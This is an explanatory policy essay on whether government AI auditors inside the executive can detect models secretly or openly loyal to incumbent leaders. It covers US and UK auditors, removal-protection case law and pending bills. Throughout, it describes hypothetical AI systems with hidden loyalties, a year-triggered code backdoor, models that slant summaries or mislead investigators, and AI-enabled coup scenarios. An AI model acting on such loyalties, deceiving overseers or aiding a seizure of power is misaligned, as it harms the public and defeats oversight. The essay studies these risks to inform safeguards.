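# Government AI Auditors Under an Executive That Might Seek Power

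## What government AI auditors do and whom they answer to

A government AI auditor is a public body that tests AI models and reports on how they behave. The United States and Britain each have one, and both belong to the executive branch, which also buys and uses AI systems. This causes no difficulty for most kinds of testing, but it does when the auditor is testing whom an AI system serves.

Suppose a government gives one AI model to all its ministries. Officials use it to draft memos, summarise intelligence and rank grant applications. Someone has shaped the model to favour the head of the government, so it leaves embarrassing reports out of its summaries and lists his preferred options first. The only people allowed to test it work for an agency whose director he appointed. He also proposes the agency's budget, and his staff decide which of its findings are secret.

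No public evidence shows that any government has run such a model, though many of the conditions for it already exist. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, note that the US government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025 and that some departments have given models like these to all their staff. When an official asks one of them for policy options, it has to list one first. Even a slight bias in that order would affect the advice that thousands of officials receive.

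### From receiving a model to reporting a finding

The developer first gives the auditor's staff access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) and its internal workings. The staff then choose what to test for, which limits what they can find. Testing whether a model can write malicious software, for example, won't reveal which politician it favours. They write tasks, run each one many times because a model's answers vary, and score the results. They also try to provoke bad behaviour with hostile prompts, a practice called red-teaming. The developer may see the results early and fix the model. The auditor then sends its findings up its reporting line, meaning the person or body that must receive them and can instruct the auditor.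 Someone on that line decides whether outsiders ever read them.

An auditor may be able to report on an AI system but lack sign-off, the power to block deployment by withholding a required approval. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

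The American AI auditor, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and does not regulate. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name it took in autumn 2026. The page describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems. Developers supply the models under agreements with CAISI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and research. These agreements build on older ones that CAISI renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

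In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. None of these clearly covers a model's loyalty to American officials, though "secure deployment" could be read to include it.

Formally, CAISI's head reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the NIST director would also serve as CAISI's acting head, which would put the two lowest positions in that line under one person. A second reporting line, to the White House, seems to have developed as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior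 CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and its cyber director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither indicates that anyone altered a finding.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It ultimately reports to the cabinet minister who heads that department, but the minister must answer questions in Parliament. This gives legislators a regular chance to question the minister, while members of Congress have to hold hearings to question their executive branch.

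### Whom a model serves

An AI system's principal is the person or group whose interests it serves. A secret loyalty is a disposition, hidden from other legitimate parties, to advance a particular principal's interests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger at length and compares such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else.

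A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor, which is a planted trigger that makes a model do something particular when a signal appears. A model with a backdoor might write faulty code whenever its input indicates that the year is 2024 and behave well otherwise. A secretly loyal model acts without a fixed cue. It might tone down an intelligence summary that incriminates its principal, then mislead an investigator a week later, because both actions help the principal. Someone gives the model this loyalty deliberately, unlike the accidental deception that many AI safety researchers worry about, in which training produces hidden aims that nobody intended.

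Open loyalty is an AI system's undisguised obedience to particular leaders, set by instructions, contract or design. Davidson thinks this is the more likely route for a head of state. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said that an executive has enough authority to declare such obedience appropriate, and so may not need to solve the technical problem of hiding it. His example was a president who insists that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief, as every drone already does, and who pushes the policy through despite loud objections. Davidson believed this went against the spirit of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that its text would rule it out.

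Open loyalty is awkward to audit because there is no hidden behaviour to find. A team that checks whether the system meets its specification will pass it, since the fault is in the specification.

### The office and the person who holds it

A government needs systems that carry out the decisions of whoever lawfully holds office. Obedience becomes a problem when a system is loyal to the current officeholder rather than to the office or the law.

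In some cases, an auditor can easily test whether a government AI system is loyal to an office or to the person who held it. The auditor simulates a handover of power and checks whose instructions the system follows. For example, a president who lost an election and left office the week before might use an old aide's account to ask for legal advice given to his successor. A system loyal to the office would refuse because he no longer holds it, while one loyal to him would hand over the advice and tell no one.

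Suppose a law lets a transport minister choose freely among road projects that meet a minimum standard. A month before an election, she tells the AI system that ranks them to put projects in closely fought districts at the top, only because her party needs the votes. Every project qualifies, and her instruction breaks no law. Simulating a change of minister would not expose the problem, because the system would do the same for her rival. In that sense it is loyal to the office, but the incumbent group (the people who currently direct the executive branch, as distinct from the offices they hold) still benefits.

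Davidson and his co-authors would forbid this with a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. They also suggest training systems to follow only orders that match the institution's official purposes. The rule is attractive but hard to apply, because good policy also wins votes and ministers everywhere time their announcements for political advantage. Somebody has to decide where public purpose ends, and Davidson and his co-authors see a danger in each option they consider. If the system follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If a committee interprets the rules, it could use an obedient system to take over. If the system interprets the rules itself, it may exploit loopholes. Their firmest advice is to search for awkward cases in advance, on a very large scale, and test models on them.

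An auditor can report the road-ranking system as faulty only if the system fails to meet some standard. If the incumbent group writes that standard, the auditor may truthfully report that the system works as intended.

### The incentive argument

The case against relying on auditors inside the executive turns mainly on incentives. Dillingham and colleagues give it in a form that breaks into five steps:

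1. An executive has good reason to find loyalties that a foreign state or a developer has planted in the models it uses, because those loyalties work against it.
2. It has no such reason to find a loyalty to itself.
3. It has the means to obtain one, because developers depend on it for contracts, for chip export licences and for restraint in antitrust enforcement.
4. The bodies in a position to test government models all belong to it.
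5. So a loyalty to the executive's own leaders is the kind that existing auditors are least likely to look for.

Few would dispute that governments want to catch foreign implants. It is slightly less safe to assume that they will be vigilant towards developers, since a leader and a company chief who need each other might both be content with a model that favours them both.

The claim about who can test is right for bodies with official standing in the United States, but too strong if it means that nobody else can examine the models. Many offices run the same commercial models as the public, so outside researchers can examine those, and Dillingham and colleagues recommend that they do. Dillingham and colleagues also write that the executive's evaluations are classified, which overstates the secrecy. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing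 its reports on models, so CAISI had published them before. NIST is also still inviting public comment on draft guidance for evaluators.

The government has real leverage over AI companies, but it is more doubtful that this leverage would lead one to plant a hidden loyalty in its model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. As precedent, Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts that it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court called that pressure unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether coercion had occurred. The episode is evidence that administrations pressure companies that control information. Asking a company to plant a hidden loyalty is much riskier, and several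 engineers would probably know about it. Davidson and his co-authors judged in April 2025 that nobody could easily do this to a prominent model unnoticed. They expected it to become easier as AI systems take over the work of building AI systems, leaving fewer people to notice. Dillingham and colleagues add that a leader might never have to ask, because a firm hoping for a contract can guess what the leader wants.

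The second step, that an executive has no reason to find a model's loyalty to itself, is the weakest because it treats the executive as a single person. Career testers may care about the law, and a cabinet rival has a strong reason to expose a model that favours the president. The next administration has the strongest reason, since it would regard a model built to be loyal to the last president as hostile. Leaders who expect to leave office might prefer a firm ban on such loyalties because they fear what their successors would do with the precedent.

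These points weaken the argument but don't refute it. The incumbent group sets an auditor's priorities, and a conscientious tester can do little without instructions, access or computing time. A change of government helps only if the election takes place and the evidence survives it.

### What human refusal now supplies

Leaders have always appointed loyalists, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI changes how many people a leader needs. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems that answer to one person replace them, that check disappears. Secretly loyal systems could also appear neutral, and exclusive access to the strongest AI would give that person a strategic advantage over everyone who might object. A coup would not need the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey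 in 1967, and Davidson told his interviewer that it could be enough if a tenth of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in the confusion.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by legal scholars in Lawfare, gives three reasons human subordinates resist unlawful orders: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who comply, and people bring their own political and moral commitments to work. An AI system has none of these reasons by default, and its makers will build it to keep government secrets, so it will not leak.

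South Korea gives the clearest recent example of the check at work. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody had given him a clear mission objective. The Diplomat (2025) reported that his refusals delayed the troops by more than 40 minutes. Legislators got into the chamber and voted to lift martial law before dawn. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, and criminal trials on charges including insurrection have begun (Won 2025, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*). Other commanders also refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* infers that personally loyal AI systems could remove this kind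 of protection.

The example supports that inference, with a complication. The colonel's stated reason was that no one could enter without a declared mission, a procedural rule that a machine could also apply. But someone who controlled the machine could delete the rule or type in a mission in a moment, while the colonel's superiors had no comparably quick way to change the minds of the humans in the chain.

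The Lawfare scholars concede that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on an elected president. Davidson accepted in the interview that AI systems bound rigidly to the law might freeze a country's arrangements, including unjust ones. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". According to the 2025 report, the whole danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of that year.

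An incumbent group that wanted such a system to pass an audit could interfere in four ways. It could appoint the auditor's head and, if the post has no removal protection (a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty), replace one who asks unwelcome questions. It could hold down the auditor's budget, which at CAISI is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It could use classification authority, the power to decide what information is secret and who may see it, to suppress a finding. And it could pressure the developer, which shapes the model before any auditor receives it.

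## The case for auditors who answer to the elected executive

Governments routinely appoint an agency's head, set its budget and decide which of its papers stay secret. An incumbent group could use these powers to make an AI auditor serve its interests, but the powers also let elections influence the people who do the testing. Those who want elected leaders to control the auditor argue that an auditor beyond their control would still hold political opinions, which voters would have no way to change.

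### Voters can fire a president

The argument dates to at least 1788, when Alexander Hamilton defended a single chief executive because shared command "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts built on that passage in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which let the president dismiss at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator. With one person in charge, he wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

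Suppose a model that helps decide welfare claims favours districts that vote for the governing party, and the auditor misses it. If the president chose the auditor's head and could have replaced her, he is responsible for the failure, and an opponent can campaign on it. If the law gives her a fixed term, responsibility is harder to assign, because he can blame her, she can blame her budget, and the legislators who wrote the law can blame them both.

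President Donald Trump's executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) applied this principle to the whole federal government. It holds that officials who "wield vast executive power" must answer to the elected president. In *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025), the White House complained that independent agencies were setting "their own performance standards". That complaint closely fits an AI auditor, because much of its work is deciding what a model must do to pass.

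However, the principle concerns officials who wield power. It applies fully to an auditor whose approval is required and less to one that can only report, since elected leaders can ignore the report and face the consequences.

### Directing the tools of government

A government must also be able to check and direct the tools it uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, whose policies forbade the use of its Claude models in weapons or surveillance programmes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that no single company should set policy beyond what Congress had passed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth likewise told Anthropic's chief executive that he would not let any company object to individual uses,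 according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

The same reasoning supports testing by the government, which would otherwise have to take the seller's word for how a model behaves. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the forerunner of UK AISI, warned in its first progress report that without government testing, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Dillingham and colleagues, who want an evaluator outside the executive, agree that any administration should review the models it deploys.

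This is a good argument against leaving the matter to developers. It does not show that the president should direct all the testing, because departments could have both their own testers and an outside auditor, as they already do for their accounts. Michael listed Congress, along with the president and the agencies, among those who should make policy, and Congress could create such an auditor.

### Secrets, attention and money

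Some tests need knowledge that only the security agencies hold, such as which software flaws foreign hackers are exploiting. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that private companies lack national security expertise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which proposes a larger CAISI in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, points out that the Commerce Department cannot originate work on top-secret data, so CAISI would need secure rooms and computers from the Energy or Defense Departments.

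Trump followed similar logic in an order of 2 June 2026. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to run a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected that Trump had not explained how the agencies would staff this work and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead it. Even an agency with access to the relevant secrets may lack people who know how to test a model.

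Tests of loyalty require less secret information. A tester needs none to simulate a handover of power, or to give a model two policy memos that are identical except for swapped party names. Models that run inside classified systems are an exception, because only people with a security clearance can observe them in use. But a government can grant clearances to people who do not report to its leaders.

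Closeness to power also brings attention and money, and Britain is the best example. The chair of the body that became UK AISI initially reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and had an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers still favour this design. The chair of a new AI Taskforce for public services also reports to the prime minister, and the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* credits an earlier vaccine unit's success to "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, whose office published the letter a day after its date.

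CAISI had no direct access to the president when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that the decision emerged from a contest among people who did have that access. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI and more than three times its staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, another edition of the proposal for a larger CAISI, would make the centre's head the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a duty to warn him directly.

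Two countries are weak evidence that closeness to the executive brings an auditor funding. Britain's auditor may have received both because one prime minister cared about the subject, and a successor with other interests could then withdraw them. Closeness also lets the auditor and the executive influence each other. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her advice may well make the Taskforce's projects safer, but advising them also gives a senior tester a stake in their success.

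### Who would audit the auditor?

Opponents of auditor independence fear that an insulated auditor could become a political power in its own right. A body with fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and sign-off over every model the government uses would decide, for all departments, what counts as a balanced summary of the immigration figures. A minister elected to change immigration policy might find that every approved model resisted drafting the new policy, and she could neither overrule the auditor nor replace its head.

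Such a body could also shape models directly. Dillingham and colleagues call evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government check a model also lets it influence how the model behaves. They had the executive in mind, but any auditor that developers need to please could use its access the same way. A protected official with strong views could keep asking for changes until a model's answers reflected them.

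Protecting an agency from the president does not remove politics from it. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, to argue that shielding an agency from the president tends to strengthen Congress's hold on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, described William Humphrey, who joined the Federal Trade Commission in 1925 after a failed run for the Senate. Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps along with his ties to lumber companies that had suffered from a commission investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful under a rule that was supposed to protect neutral experts.

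How worrying this is depends on the auditor's powers. An auditor that only reports, and publishes its methods so that others can repeat its tests, has little power to abuse. One whose approval is required is more dangerous, and its decisions should be open to appeal in court or a vote of the legislature.

The president can dismiss auditors inside the executive who run a bad test, but he first has to find out that it was bad. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the classified process of June 2026 because no outside party has the expertise to catch its errors. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards.

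### The federal rules on "unbiased AI"

The Trump administration has already applied this view to AI models. Under an order of July 2025, which appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agency heads may buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
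- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. New contracts must include the principles, and a vendor that fails to correct a breach must pay for removing its model.

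A model secretly loyal to a president would plainly break the neutrality principle, since its partisan judgements would be hidden from the user. It is less clear whether an openly loyal model would break it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. A developer could argue that a preference written there is allowed because every official can read it. An agency could answer that the model is still partisan, and the agency's view would prevail.

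The White House budget office, OMB, turned the principles into instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). Each agency judges the models it buys, using information from the vendor. The agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing the model or its data, user guidance, and a way for users to send the vendor complaints about biased answers.

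An agency that wants more information may ask how the developer trained the model, which answers the model's filters block, and how the model scored on the vendor's own bias tests, such as matched pairs of questions on political topics. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable, so most will have no white-box access. Neither document gives CAISI a role in judging compliance. OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems but does not require it, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

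Most of the evidence therefore comes from vendors assessing their own models. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB never asks for independent tests of these models and sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. The updated card for Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, does not contain the word "bias". She also criticises the complaints channel because it leads to the vendor. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since OMB also told agencies to create procedures for their own staff to report violations.

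Hickok's organisation and others told OMB that Grok breached the order, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and outputs that doubted the Holocaust death toll. Agencies kept expanding their use of Grok. The accusation comes from campaigners and does not rest on a systematic test, but it still shows the limits of the arrangement, because the complaint went to the same executive that had written the rule and bought the model. The complainants cannot enforce the order in court, because under its last section it creates no enforceable rights.

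One of OMB's optional questions is about changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Agencies have no matching question about changes made at the request of federal officials. The omission may be innocent, but anyone worried about loyalty to the incumbent group would have included that question.

Defenders of the rules have a fair answer to much of this criticism. Every buyer writes specifications, and the government's are public and signed by the person responsible for them. Voters who find them slanted can elect someone else, and the next president can replace the specifications on the first day in office.

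Until then, the executive judges each model "against its own baseline", as Dillingham and colleagues put it. Trump's order counts incorporating concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as a distortion, and names no ideology from his own side. OMB dropped the reference to DEI when it restated the principle, which makes the memorandum more even-handed. But agencies led by the president's appointees still decide what neutral means, and they may not notice a tilt towards his views. A president of another party could write the opposite list, and the testers would miss the opposite tilt.

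The same problem affects tests of whether a model obeys the law. Trump's February 2025 executive order makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions binding on all executive branch employees. A government tester checking whether a model refuses unlawful orders would have to accept the president's view of which orders are unlawful.

### What voters would need to know

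Elections are a slow remedy because a president serves four years. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Voters also judge a president on prices, wars and much else, so a biased summarising tool is unlikely to decide many votes.

A more serious difficulty is that voters cannot blame a president for something they never learn about. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The halted reports may have had nothing to do with loyalty. But the case for elected control assumes that the public can see how leaders use it, so supporters of that control have good reason to want a law requiring publication. Such a law would leave the president in charge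 of the auditor but make its findings harder to hide.

Even full publication would come too late if the model had already affected the election. A model that leaves embarrassing facts out of official briefings changes what ministers tell the public before the vote.

### The checks that remain

Supporters of elected control do not rely on elections alone. Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". Courts, career staff, the press and rival agencies also constrain a president, as some events in 2026 suggest. Unnamed sources told the Journal about the halt on CAISI's reports, and Senator Ted Budd, of the president's own party, wrote to question it. The administration was also divided over Anthropic. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to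 help reopen access to the company's models, while another White House official pushed for different terms.

These people could object because they knew what was happening. If an AI system had a secret loyalty, they could not leak or contest it until somebody found it, and finding it is the auditor's job.

Staff also have less job security than before. Gorsuch noted a 2026 rule that moved "tens of thousands" of federal posts into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Replacing staff with AI systems would also mean fewer leaks, and legal scholars writing in Lawfare point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. They also expect AI to act so quickly that a court may not be able to stop an unlawful programme in time to prevent the damage. Victims would have to sue the federal government afterwards,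 which is difficult. Rival agencies are a weaker check if they all rely on the same model for analysis.

The Lawfare scholars grant that AI could make the government more efficient and more responsive to the president, which is a large benefit for supporters of elected control. But if a department of a thousand officials keeps fifty and gives the rest of the work to AI agents, only fifty officials are left who might notice that its model favours the president, and much more depends on whether the auditor is free to check for this.

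## Independence by statute inside the executive branch

Congress could protect the auditor's independence by law while leaving the office inside the executive branch. The auditor would stay close to the departments that use AI and to the secrets it sometimes needs, but the incumbent group would have fewer ways to punish the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

The proposal usually has six parts, each meant to block a particular move by the executive. Suppose CAISI's staff discover that a model used in most federal offices softens any summary that embarrasses the president. A founding statute would stop the commerce secretary from closing the centre or folding it into another office. No law currently sets out CAISI's duties, so the executive can rewrite them. A fixed term that spans two presidencies would stop a new president from appointing his own director on taking office, and removal protection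 would stop him from dismissing the director over the finding. CAISI's director has neither protection, and according to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the post in April 2026.

A separate budget line would stop a secretary from moving the testers' money to other work. A duty to publish would get the finding to outsiders even if the head preferred to withhold it. Protected hiring would let the centre recruit on merit and shield testers from dismissal over their results, so nobody could bypass a stubborn director by replacing her staff.

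These parts depend on one another. A director with a ten-year term cannot run tests without a computing budget, and a well-funded centre may never publish its results if its director is afraid to.

### What the bills would do for CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the revised text it worked from, would write CAISI into law and keep it at NIST. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through the under secretary who runs NIST, so the reporting line would not change.

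The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI's appropriation has not risen for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and the bill would double it. Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

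Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap of 15 on specially paid experts, then withdrew both. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI could use more resources. The low funding does not seem to come from a lack of goodwill.

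Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to large AI developers and the private auditors it would license. Those developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

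| Protection | AI Security and Innovation Act (committee text) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, expiring after five years | Yes, expiring after three years |
| Fixed term | None | None |
| Removal protection | None | None |
| Separate budget line | $20 million a year, subject to annual appropriation | $100 million a year, subject to appropriation, plus fees that the director can spend without further approval |
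| Duty to publish | None: the director may publish evaluations | Summaries of private audits, with redactions; no duty to publish CAISI's own tests |
| Protected hiring | Higher pay for up to 15 experts; the secretary appoints all staff | Higher pay without the cap; the secretary appoints all staff |

Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That protection would last only as long as the law. A president who disliked the centre could let the law expire or veto its renewal, without having to explain himself as he would if he closed it.

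The hiring rules let the government compete with AI companies on salary, up to the vice president's pay, but they don't protect testers from political pressure or dismissal. Because the secretary makes the appointments, even an independent-minded director would have to work with staff the secretary chose.

The committee's text weakened the bill's publication rules by dropping the original requirement that the director publish the centre's standards and guidelines. Both bills also forbid CAISI to make public any information a developer has supplied, unless the developer consents. This clause makes sense for trade secrets, but a developer that had built a model to favour the president would be very unlikely to consent.

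Neither text requires CAISI to check whom a model serves. The committee's text lets the director evaluate any AI system she considers relevant, so such checks would depend on her willingness to do them. The draft's private auditors would look for "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The draft also orders the commerce secretary to study how the government pressures AI companies over what their systems may express.

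Both texts require an annual report to the House and Senate committees that oversee CAISI, but the secretary submits it under the committee's text and the director submits it under the draft. Neither text requires the report to include test results. The difference still deserves more notice than it gets, because a director who reports in her own name at least has a regular chance to warn Congress.

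Neither text has become law. Transformer judged that a clause overriding state AI laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. No federal AI framework had got out of committee by mid-August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that a congressman wanted a September committee vote on another House bill. The draft took its text on CAISI from a February Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which also has the commerce secretary choose the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

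### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Cook*

Four days after the committee vote, the Supreme Court made it much harder to add the missing removal protection. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president but has no clause on dismissing officials, apart from impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because presidents must be able to control the people who carry out the laws for them.

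*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the case about William Humphrey's dismissal, made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The justices reasoned that the commission exercised no executive power because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress relied on that reasoning to create dozens of agencies.

The Court began to narrow *Humphrey's* in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). It refused to extend the precedent to an agency with a single head, and struck down the director's protection from dismissal without cause. A year later it did the same for the housing finance regulator. By then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court recognised only two exceptions to the president's power of dismissal, one for expert bodies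 with several members and no substantial executive power, and one for "inferior officers" with limited duties. CAISI has a single director, so a law that let the president dismiss her only for cause would already have been at risk of being struck down if her job involved executive power.

*Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, overruled *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against businesses in its own hearings, and sues in federal court, and that whoever exercises this power must answer to the president. An agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties".

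On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four, refusing to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had written to Cook in August 2025 that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements and that he was removing her. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court reasoned that the First and Second Banks of the United States operated free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money, and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition.

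An AI auditor has no comparable historical predecessor. Its supporters could argue that the same fear applies, since people won't trust a test's result if they suspect the test is political. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why the principle should protect only monetary policy. But only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases, so a new exception would probably need the vote of at least one of them, and Roberts tied the existing exception closely to the history of the banks.

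*Cook* could also matter to an auditor because it sets out some of what removal protection requires where that protection is valid. The Court held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post, not merely a wish for a more agreeable replacement. A Federal Reserve governor must also get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Those rulings interpret the Federal Reserve's own law, but if courts read another statute the same way, a president could not dismiss a protected auditor on a vague accusation immediately after a bad report.

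### What *Slaughter* leaves open

Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power. He left the position of specialist courts such as the Tax Court undecided, and said little or nothing about three groups that matter more to an AI auditor.

One is offices that have no executive power. Roberts wrote that all that remains of *Humphrey's* is the observation that such an agency "need not fall within the rule of Presidential removal". He noted that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts, a florists' society and Georgetown University without making them part of the executive. He also cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case in which the Court contrasted the power to bring lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate.

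Another is inferior officers, who have some authority but work under a superior. In 1886 the Court held that Congress could protect such an officer from dismissal at will when the head of a department had appointed him, and in 1988 it upheld protection for an independent prosecutor. The *Slaughter* majority did not say whether those rulings stand. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his reasoning extends to inferior officers.

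Appointment by the commerce secretary probably makes CAISI's director an inferior officer, the category in which removal protection has its best surviving precedents, even though it looks like the weakest feature of both bills. A director appointed by the president with the Senate's consent and answerable only to him would resemble the FTC's commissioners. But an inferior officer has a superior, so a secretary who could not dismiss the director could still instruct her to test something else. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether a president could now dismiss such an officer himself.

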